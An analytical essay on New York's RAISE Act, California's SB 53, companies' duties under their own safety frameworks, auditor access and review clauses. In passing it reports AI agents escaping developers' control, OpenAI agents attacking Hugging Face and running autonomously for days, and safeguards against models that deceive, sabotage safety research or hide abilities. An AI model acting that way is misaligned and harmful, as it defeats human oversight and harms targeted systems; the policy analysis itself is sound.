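New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, with a near-unanimous vote in the Senate, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Newsom signed California's SB 53 more than three months later. That December, Governor Hochul agreed to sign the New York bill only if the legislature would then replace nearly all of it with text based on California's weaker law. This is the clearest case so far of SB 53 limiting a stronger bill, although without SB 53 New York might have ended up with no law at all.

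### The bill the legislature passed

The central rule in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk ...". Another clause required them to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. A developer could not satisfy these substantive mandates just by publishing an accurate account of its own policy.

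Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. When another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented it. This limit partly answered the trade associations' complaint that the bill blamed developers for other people's misuse.

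"Deploying" a model included a company's own use of it, except for training, testing and legal compliance. A developer therefore could not avoid the ban by using a dangerous model only in-house.

The bill applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Its definition of a frontier model included smaller models made by knowledge distillation if their computing cost exceeded $5 million. Knowledge distillation means training a model on a larger one, or on its output, until it has similar abilities.

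Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, even if nobody had been hurt. The theft of model weights, a critical failure of safety controls, or a model acting without a user's request would have counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. She could also have asked for a court injunction ordering a company to stop deploying a model.

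The bill contained no audit requirement, although law firms' summaries, including Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), list one among its duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the bill originally required audits and protected whistleblowers, and that legislators removed both provisions before the June vote. SB 53 cannot have caused those cuts, because Wiener did not add disclosure duties to it until July.

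### Hochul's rewrite

In New York, legislators traditionally hold a bill until the governor asks for it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* warned in June 2025 that Hochul could use this custom to delay acting on the RAISE Act until the end of the year. She had done so with a ban on non-compete agreements, which the legislature passed in June 2023 and she vetoed that December. The delay mattered because California's SB 53 became law while the RAISE Act was waiting.

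When Hochul called the bill up in the second week of December, her office crossed out the whole text and substituted that of California's SB 53 almost word for word. The sponsors had intended to go beyond SB 53. Legislators received the substitution as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), which saw the draft. The proposal led a source to tell Lapowsky that a law meant as a floor would "suddenly become the ceiling".

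Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that AI companies and startups had been asking for the bill to match California's more closely. Julie Samuels, who runs the trade group Tech:NYC, told City & State that if both states had similar frameworks, "we've just created a national standard". Dayen reported in The American Prospect that Tech:NYC had recently held a fundraiser for Hochul, as had Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill.

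The week the bill was rewritten, the super PAC Leading the Future launched an ad against Bores, months before his congressional primary. Bores called it "a message to the governor", according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure after NY Gov Hochul severely*. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson said that campaign donations had no effect on government decisions.

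Donations came from both sides, since Bores had also held a fundraiser that brought Hochul $250,000. Lapowsky's sources added that the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had asked, because the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. Hochul could have kept that language if she had only been giving the lobbyists what they wanted. Instead she copied California's whole statute, which suggests that having a finished text available affected the result independently of the lobbying.

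Legislative leaders would not accept an exact copy of California's law, and City & State's sources thought a veto was likely unless Hochul compromised. She did, and signed the original bill on 19 December on the basis of an agreed set of changes. The Senate passed those changes by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January 2026, and the Assembly followed on 11 March, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026).

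The original bill was due to take effect on 19 March, ninety days after it became law. Hochul signed its replacement on 27 March. New York's ban on unreasonably risky deployments therefore seems to have been in force for eight days, after both houses had voted to repeal it.

### What the sponsors lost and won back

The comparison below draws on the June bill, press accounts of Hochul's draft, and the chapter amendment (New York State Senate, *An act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Where the press did not describe a clause of the draft, the entry follows SB 53, which the draft copied almost word for word.

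| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban | No ban | Lost |
| Appropriate safeguards | Required | Not required | Not required | Lost |
| Who has the heavier duties | Companies that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the proposal | Replaced |
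| Distilled models | Covered if computing cost exceeds $5 million | No special coverage | No special coverage | Lost |
| Incidents to report | Include events showing increased risk | Mostly events that have caused harm | Same as the proposal | Narrowed |
| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | Kept |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | Added |
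| Description of safety practices | Testing procedure "in detail" | General approach | How the developer "handles" ten topics, "in detail" | Partly kept |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | None | Every three months | Every three months, or as agreed | Added |
| Casualties that make a risk count | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 | Tightened |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Mostly lost |
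| Specialised state office | None | None | New office, paid for by large developers | Added |

California's text improved the bill in a few places. It lowered the casualty threshold and added regular summaries of internal risk. It also covered developers whose models passed 10^26 operations at a computing cost below $100 million. They would have had no duties under the June bill, but now have to publish a basic report and disclose critical safety incidents. More companies may fall into this group as computing gets cheaper.

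Companies with high costs and low revenue gained more from the change. Suppose a startup has spent $200 million training frontier models and earns $20 million a year. The June bill would have imposed every duty on it, including the deployment ban. The amended law spares it the heavier duties and the penalties. City & State pointed out that many AI developers raise large sums from investors before they earn much, so such a gap between spending and revenue is realistic.

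Removing the clause that specifically covered distilled models may matter less than it seems. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook", because the clause was meant to reach companies such as DeepSeek, which reportedly used distillation. But the June bill applied only to developers whose total computing costs for frontier models exceeded $100 million, so a company that used distillation to train its models cheaply might not have been covered anyway.

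The 72-hour deadline was the sponsors' most visible success. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes "strong efforts" to extend it to as many as 15 days. But the deadline now applies to a much shorter list of events, which excludes the theft of model weights unless it results in death or injury.

Bores argued that the deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the resulting law the strongest in the country. New York went beyond California on reporting and oversight, but the sponsors did not win back any rule on how safe a model has to be.

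Groups that had wanted different bills all welcomed this one. Tech:NYC (2025) praised the alignment with California as a step toward reducing "patchwork policy", while The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which had campaigned for the bill, called the signing a "key victory". Lobbyists for the Secure AI Project, another supporter, called it a "historic win" for their client in Monday Morning Memo's *Decision Time* (2025). The bill's text is a better guide to the outcome than these statements, because campaigners rarely say they have lost.

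### Hochul's reasons

In her approval message, Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She called the agreed changes "certain clarifications" and listed published frameworks with standardised criteria, incident reports within 72 hours, an allowance for what a developer may not know about a model that someone else has modified, and the new office. She did not list the removal of the deployment ban, which was arguably a change of substance.

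Her complaint about specificity has some merit when applied to the ban. The June bill did not define an unreasonable risk or an appropriate safeguard. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense* objected that this gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion". If a developer's tests suggested that a new model would slightly help a trained chemist make a nerve agent, the company would have to decide whether that risk was unreasonable, with up to $10 million at stake if a court later disagreed.

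Courts make similar judgments in ordinary negligence cases, however. Hochul removed the ban, but legislators could have kept it and given courts more guidance. SB 1047, for example, would have let a court compare a developer's safety protocol with those of companies building similar models.

Hochul's wish to match California explains her other cuts better than a lack of specificity does. A maximum fine of $10 million is as specific as one of $1 million, and a company can measure both its spending on computing and its revenue. When Hochul signed the bill, she said that it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", Axios reported. The ceiling view therefore has good evidence on fines and coverage, because Hochul proposed California's terms and nothing in her stated objection required them.

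### Whether the alternative was a veto

Supporters of the floor view can reply that SB 53 saved the RAISE Act from a veto. According to MultiState, Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its text, and the legislature was not going to override her. Kinniburgh (2025), in *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025*, calls overrides "unheard of in Albany", even for bills that passed unanimously. The sponsors needed a text that Hochul would accept, and SB 53 gave them one that another Democratic governor had already signed.

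The veto threat is weaker evidence for this than it appears. City & State's sources expected Hochul to veto the bill because legislative leaders would refuse a straight copy of California's SB 53. Since the threat arose from a dispute over SB 53, it cannot show what she would have done without that law.

Her record does not settle the matter either. Kinniburgh counted 228 bills that she vetoed or negotiated amendments to in 2025, or 27 percent, but that figure does not separate vetoes from amendments. She was willing to use either on a bill she disliked. In the same month she vetoed a health privacy bill that the Business Council and more than 50 other organisations had lobbied against, and signed a consumer protection bill subject to what Monday Morning Memo called a "significant" amendment.

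If Hochul would otherwise have signed the June bill unchanged, SB 53 led to the loss of the deployment ban and everything else the sponsors gave up. If she would have removed the ban herself but kept the wider reporting duties and larger fines, SB 53 led to the loss of those duties and fines. If she would have vetoed the bill, New York has a law because of SB 53, though the gain was modest because California's law already bound the same companies.

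The second possibility seems the most likely. The ban closely resembled the one in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, and it was the part of the bill that best fitted Hochul's complaint about specificity. She could have demanded its removal through a chapter amendment even if California had not passed SB 53. SB 53 probably did not cause the ban's removal, but it may well have determined how much else was cut from the bill.

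The best evidence would be drafts that Hochul's staff wrote between the bill's passage in June and the signing of SB 53 on 29 September. If those drafts already removed the ban and cut the fines, California mainly supplied the wording for changes Hochul wanted anyway. If they kept the fines and the wider reporting duties, and later drafts dropped them, SB 53 probably lowered New York's standard. A veto message drafted that summer would support the view that SB 53 saved the bill from a veto. Accounts from the negotiators would also help, especially from those who no longer need the governor's goodwill.

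New York's later choices could also show how much uniformity mattered. If California adopts stricter rules, a governor who wants the two states to match will have a reason to raise New York's standard, just as Hochul had a reason to lower it in 2025. If New York refuses to follow, its interest in a "unified benchmark" will look more like a preference for light rules, and SB 53 will look more like a convenient justification for the 2025 cuts than their cause.

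## Whether a duty to follow one's own framework constrains a company

The floor view holds only if companies' own safety frameworks bind them. If a company can comply by promising very little, the laws will produce little evidence and give later legislators a weak text to build on. All the evidence so far comes from California, because the RAISE Act is not yet in force.

### Changing the standard instead of breaking it

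A company that departs from its framework can face a civil penalty under SB 53, but it may change the framework. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days.

No official has to approve the change, and the law does not define an adequate justification. "Our competitors have dropped this safeguard" would probably be enough, if true. The law also sets no waiting period. Suppose a company's framework requires an outside test for biological weapons risk before every release. The company deletes the requirement on 1 March, releases a model without the test on 10 March, and publishes the new framework on 30 March. The statute does not specify whether the company had to follow the old version, which was still on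 its website, when it released the model. The attorney general could argue that leaving the old version online misled the public. The company would answer that the law gave it 30 days to publish the change.

A well-advised company will nearly always amend its framework rather than break it, because breaking it risks a lawsuit, while amending it first risks only bad publicity.

A company can make its own framework harder to change. The framework must describe how the company revisits and updates it, and the company must comply with what it has written. If the framework says the board must approve every change, skipping the vote would be a violation. But the law does not require this kind of restriction, and few companies have an obvious reason to adopt one voluntarily.

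### The advantage of vague promises

Once a broken promise can lead to a penalty, companies have a reason to promise less, or to promise it less precisely. These invented clauses all describe how a company tests for chemical weapons risk:

| Wording in the framework | What the attorney general would have to prove |
|---|---|
| "Two outside laboratories will put 200 questions on nerve agents to the model. We will not release it if it answers more than 40 correctly." | The company skipped the test, or released the model after a score above 40 |
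| "We will conduct appropriate testing before release." | The testing was inappropriate, by a standard that the framework does not supply |
| "We consider chemical weapons risk in our release decisions." | Nobody at the company considered it |

A company might choose the second wording for honest reasons. If the 200 questions leaked onto the internet and into the model's training data, the precise clause would require staff to keep running a useless test until someone amended the framework. An outsider who reads only the framework cannot easily tell whether the company chose the wording for sensible flexibility or for evasion.

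SB 53 limits vagueness in a few ways. A framework has to cover all ten topics, and a company that leaves one out can face a penalty for publishing a non-compliant document. The ban on misleading statements makes it risky for a company to write a vague framework while claiming elsewhere that its safeguards are strict. Publicity adds some pressure, since a company that replaces "more than 40" with "appropriate" must publish the new wording and defend it. But that pressure is weaker on a company whose framework was vague from the start, because it has no specific promise to retract.

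Companies wrote many of their current promises when breaking them carried no legal penalty in California. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, more than twice as many as the five that SB 53 then covered as large developers. They found most risk management was still voluntary. If the duty to comply encourages vagueness, the revisions companies have made since January 2026 should have made their frameworks vaguer.

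A researcher could test this by grading successive versions of each framework against the ten topics and counting how many commitments name a test, a number or a deadline. The comparison in *Introducing SB53.info* cannot answer the question, because it was done before the duty took effect and used a stricter draft of the bill.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge. It took effect on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 came into force. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

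SB 53 could not have prevented the change, because it requires a framework to describe how a company applies safeguards but does not require it to cover the company's readiness to pause. The law could not have delayed the change either, because it has no notice period.

SB 53 probably added little public exposure either. Anthropic was publishing its safety policy before any law required it to, and reporters noticed the missing pledge at once. The law would matter more for a company that wanted to drop such a pledge without announcing it. It would also have mattered if Anthropic had kept the pledge in its policy but not followed it, since the attorney general could have sued.

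SB 53 may not have covered the pledge, because a company can keep a voluntary safety policy alongside the framework it publishes to comply with the law. OpenAI, for example, has both a Frontier Governance Framework and an older safety policy called the Preparedness Framework. A company with two such documents could word its compliance framework cautiously and put its ambitious pledges in the voluntary policy.

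The statute defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that a policy fitting that definition counts as a framework whatever the company calls it. A court would have to decide, but the ban on misleading statements would apply to both documents either way.

Critics could go further and argue that SB 53 encourages companies to delete their boldest promises. Before 2026, breaking a pledge to pause would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, but afterwards it might also have led to a lawsuit. A company that doubts it will keep a promise therefore has a reason to withdraw it early. There is no sign that this motivated Anthropic. Semafor described Anthropic's aim as avoiding slower development, and competition would have created that pressure without any law.

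Anthropic had warned of the same competitive pressure when it endorsed SB 53. But requiring every large developer to publish its safety framework does not reduce the disadvantage of pausing while rivals continue.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, and it depended on the wording of the company's framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was its first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but chose that category as a precaution because it could not rule it out.

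The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework requires extra safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, in case they deceive their developer, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

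OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said The Midas Project had misread it. On OpenAI's reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex. The company said the model had not shown such autonomy in testing and that its internal experts agreed.

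In response, The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had admitted it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies, and that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

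The allegation remains unproven. The Midas Project had only OpenAI's published material to work from, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Even so, OpenAI's concession that its text was ambiguous shows how much a company can gain from loose drafting, because a court may hesitate to penalise it for choosing the easier of two plausible readings.

Good faith might not protect OpenAI completely, though. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers a company's statements but not its failure to follow its framework. If a court found that the framework required the safeguards, SB 53 would not expressly excuse an honest misreading. The misreading might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

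OpenAI also put its clarification in a report on one model. If the clarification narrowed the safeguard, it was arguably a material change, and OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework and justify the change. If it only explained what the text had always meant, OpenAI had no such duty. The amendment rule would constrain companies much less if they could routinely narrow their frameworks through interpretation.

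The dispute arose partly because OpenAI had been cautious. If it had decided that the evidence did not justify a High classification, nobody could have asked about the extra safeguards. A duty to follow one's own framework can therefore discourage a company from placing a model in a higher risk category until the evidence is firm, when a safety law should encourage that caution.

The same safeguards came up again after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Fortune that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy", so OpenAI's earlier defence no longer applied. His point is strong for the newer models, which reportedly operated on their own for days, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability in February.

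Experts also asked whether the newer models had crossed the "Critical" threshold, the highest in the Preparedness Framework (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguard and security standards. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the attack but acknowledged that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, since the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the definition.

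Even a pledge to halt can therefore depend on how a company interprets its own definitions. Read literally, the pledge also lets development resume once OpenAI has specified the standards, even if it has not yet met them.

Nolan's July article described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement. That description was accurate before 2026. If the Preparedness Framework counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, California can now penalise the company for departing from it, as Nolan's February article explained.

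### Compliance and enforcement so far

On 10 August, six months after the first allegation, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local.

Her remark suggests that the law had not given legislators a way to find out whether any company had broken it. It is not evidence that one had. The clause that lets state officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to those summaries to staff who need them. The attorney general's first anonymised report on whistleblowers' disclosures is not due until 2027.

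No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 as of 23 November 2026. That could mean that the companies are complying, that their frameworks are too vague to break, or that the state cannot detect violations.

California has taken OpenAI to court, but mainly under older laws. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to the company at the end of September in a press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and the state sued on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community.

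The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Those accusations closely resemble conduct that SB 53 penalises, namely making misleading statements about risk management and departing from a published framework. Because unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. But the state did not make SB 53 one of its two main claims.

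The older laws may have been more useful to the state. SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times the $2,500 per violation that the state is seeking from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. But the state also wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. When a developer breaches its main duties, SB 53 provides only for penalties. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models could matter far more than a fine.

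OpenAI told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It said it would keep working with the attorney general. No court had ruled on the state's claims when IBTimes UK reported on the suit.

Private groups have also turned to older law, since only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out a case by the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent continued harm. If they are right, a company could follow its framework faithfully and still leave the public in danger.

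### What an outside auditor would add

The attorney general's complaint also says the state could learn little without the company's help. OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, the company then refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, but if a state with subpoena power struggles to get records after a notorious attack, a watchdog reading published documents has little chance of detecting a less visible violation.

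An auditor with a legal right to the records could have settled much of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex:

| Question | What outsiders had | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Did the framework require the extra safeguards? | The published wording and OpenAI's explanation of it | Records of how staff interpreted the wording before the dispute |
| Were the safeguards in place? | Published documents that did not appear to show them | Monitoring logs, internal deployment records and interviews |
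| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI's account of its proxy tests | Full test results and the model itself, to run further tests |

The first two questions are about compliance and mostly require documents and staff. The third is about the model and requires technical access, which companies resist giving because it could expose trade secrets and private data.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much technical access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's depth of access to a model's internal calculations, its number of queries, and its size, which served as the measure of its computing power.

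The value of access depended on the task. When auditors estimated whether a model treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. Internal access was decisive when they had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a question or swapped in its answer to a different one. The layers nearest the input helped most in that task. When auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models, they gained most from the first layer of internal access, and deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

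The swapped-answer result matters most for a law that relies on companies' own accounts. An auditor who sees only the outputs a company provides may be unable to tell whether they are genuine. But the experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, so it is uncertain how much access an auditor would need to detect the same trick in a frontier model. Goyal and colleagues also did not test how useful documents and logs are, which an auditor checking compliance would need most.

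The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can limit an inquiry when it sets the terms. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. The public learned a great deal from their findings about what the agents did. But an audit under a framework law would have to cover the questions they left out, so the auditor would need the right to choose what to investigate and the right to report the answers to the state.

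Giving auditors better access would not fix the problem of vague frameworks. An auditor can establish that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But if the company promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor must either accept the company's view of what is appropriate or apply a standard from somewhere else. A law that required audits but let companies set the standard would make precise promises easier to enforce, which would give companies another reason to avoid making them.

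## Whether the laws' review clauses keep them current

An auditor can hold a company to a stricter standard only if someone adopts one, and AI changes faster than most legislatures update their laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both include some means of keeping up with those changes. A review clause requires an agency to reassess a law at set times and report or recommend changes, while a rulemaking power lets an agency add or change requirements itself. Newsom's office described SB 53 in 2026 as "designed to be updated", and the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), opens its list of five main points with "The law is designed to evolve."

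If review clauses do keep the laws current, that supports the floor view, because supporters of stricter rules would not need to win a new political fight every time the technology changed. But California's clauses mostly produce advice about which companies the law should cover. New York's new office can add some duties itself, though it probably can't change who is covered.

### California's yearly reports

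The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. "Frontier model" is meant to cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" is meant to cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" is meant to cover those that are "well-resourced".

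Under the statute, the department can only recommend changes to the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the legislature has to adopt any change. A law-firm blog post, Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), incorrectly says that the department must "update the law".

The department could recommend a narrower law as well as a broader one. Orrick presents the review as an answer to "scope creep", in which more models cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. The projection Mondaq cited has more than 200 models above the threshold by 2030. If only 20 of those were near the frontier, the department would have good grounds to recommend a higher threshold, which would exempt many of the others.

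The statute also requires the department to consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. The department should favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether the law will apply. It must also follow any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the act's purposes.

These criteria make it easier to justify keeping a computing threshold than replacing it with a test of what models can do. A company can estimate its computing before training a model, but it cannot know how well the model will hack until after training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still expected the department to be free to propose capability-based criteria. It quoted the 2025 working group's advice that policymakers should be able "to change the metrics altogether", as well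 as adjust the numbers.

Also starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services sends the legislature and the governor anonymised summaries of incidents, and the attorney general sends them anonymised summaries of whistleblower reports. Neither agency has to make recommendations.

Because the law covers so few companies, an anonymized report may contain little information. If the office reviewed two incidents in a year and newspapers had covered both, legislators could learn less from a report vague enough to hide the companies than from the newspapers. The statute also does not require the office to report on the summaries of internal-use risk that companies send the state, although these arrive even in years without incidents.

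Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can make regulations only to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's. It cannot use this power to shorten the 15-day deadline or add to the list of incidents that developers must report.

### New York's new office

New York placed its office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) confirms that the office itself holds the rulemaking power. Morrison Foerster calls that power broad. The office can write rules to implement the act and impose reporting or publication requirements beyond those in the statute. MultiState quotes the purpose of these added requirements as "to facilitate safety and transparency".

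This power could fix one of the main weaknesses of both laws, the lack of a common format for what companies publish. The office could, for example, order every large developer to publish results from the same tests in the same form, without another vote by the legislature. Outsiders could then compare developers much as residents could compare factories using the Toxics Release Inventory.

However, the office's express power to add requirements covers only information. The office could easily justify a rule requiring developers to publish any outside assessment they had commissioned, but a rule forcing them to commission one would be harder to defend, and a company would have reason to challenge it in court. The office almost certainly could not restore the ban on unreasonably risky deployments, because the legislature repealed it.

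Fees from large developers fund this work, and the office learns from registrations which companies it oversees. In its disclosure statement, a privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the minimum stake is 50 percent. But a company that believes it falls below the law's thresholds has no reason to file, so registration will not reveal it.

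| Provision | Who acts | When | Subject | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of definitions | California Department of Technology | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | Frontier model, frontier developer, large frontier developer | Advises the legislature |
| Incident summary | California Office of Emergency Services | Yearly from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Informs the legislature and governor |
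| Whistleblower summary | California attorney general | Yearly from 2027 | Reports from safety employees | Informs the legislature and governor |
| Federal substitutes | The California and New York offices that receive incident reports | When they choose | Incident reporting | Binding |
| Rulemaking | New York office | When it chooses | Implementing the act, and extra reporting or publication | Binding |
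| Registration and fees | Large developers, under the New York office | Statement every two years | Identity, ownership and the office's costs | Binding |
| Yearly report | New York office | From 1 January 2028 | Critical safety incidents | Informs the governor and other authorities |

### A frontier model below the threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. Take a level of ability that needs exactly 10^26 operations today. If that pace continued, the computing needed to reach the same level after *t* months would be

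*C(t) = 10^26 × 2^(−t/16)*

The requirement would fall to half the legal threshold after 16 months and to a tenth of it, or 10^25 operations, after about 53 months. To keep covering models with that level of ability, legislators would have to halve the threshold every 16 months. The most advanced companies may keep using far more than 10^26 operations to reach new abilities, so the threshold could still cover their newest models while missing others that match the leading models of a few years earlier.

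Some models of concern fell below the threshold from the start. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that the threshold would not cover DeepSeek's latest models. Tests by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had indicated that the DeepSeek models were far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose that in March 2027 a company finds a much more efficient training method and releases a model that matches the best in the world but took only 6 × 10^25 operations to train. The company earns $2 billion a year but has never used more computation to train a model. Neither state would treat it as a frontier developer, so it would not have to publish a safety framework or report a critical safety incident, whatever the model could do.

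In California, the Department of Technology's first recommendations would have been due two months before the release, and its next by January 2028. If it then recommended a lower threshold and the legislature passed a bill in the summer of 2028, the change would normally take effect in January 2029, after the company had spent 22 months outside the law.

California's quickest ways to cover the company do not use the review clause, because legislators can act without waiting for the department. SB 53 took effect about six months after Wiener added its disclosure duties. On the same schedule, a bill amended in July 2027 could cover the company by January 2028, ten months after the release. An urgency bill, which needs two-thirds of each house, could take effect as soon as the governor signed it.

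New York's legislature would probably have to act too if the thresholds were to change. New York State Senate's *A. 9449* writes the revenue threshold into the statute, and the RAISE Act also fixes the computing threshold there. An agency ordinarily cannot change a number set by statute. The RAISE Act took almost nineteen months to go from first passage to its effective date, although a short amendment with the governor's support could move much faster.

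The answer changes if a company already covered by the laws releases the efficient model. The company would still be a large frontier developer, but most of California's duties apply only to its frontier models, those trained above the threshold. It would not have to publish a transparency report on the new model or cover it in its framework. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but does not require it. The whistleblower section is broader and protects a safety employee who reports a catastrophic danger from any of the company's foundation models, a broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models.

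New York's office might be able to close this gap by requiring registered developers to report on any model that matches the abilities of their frontier models. The company could object that the act concerns only frontier models, but the office could reasonably argue that the information serves safety and transparency. Writing the rule and taking public comments could take months but would not require legislation. The rule would not address the newcomer in the first version of the example.

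### What the reviews leave out

SB 53's review clause does only part of what Newsom's office claimed for the law, because the department makes recommendations only about which companies the law covers, not about what those companies must do.

| Part of the law | Scheduled recommendations in California | Change by rule in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and revenue thresholds | Yes | Probably not |
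| Definition of a critical safety incident | No | Probably not, though the office might require reports on other events |
| What companies must publish | No | Yes, the office can add to it |
| Independent audits | No | Doubtful |
| Required level of safety | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | No | No |

The omission of the incident definition has already mattered. After the attack on Hugging Face, Newsom turned to a separate expert review to reconsider that definition. The Department of Technology must assess "recent evidence and developments", but it could fulfil its duty by recommending no change to the three definitions, without mentioning the attack. It may comment more widely, but SB 53 doesn't require any agency to assess whether disclosure is still enough.

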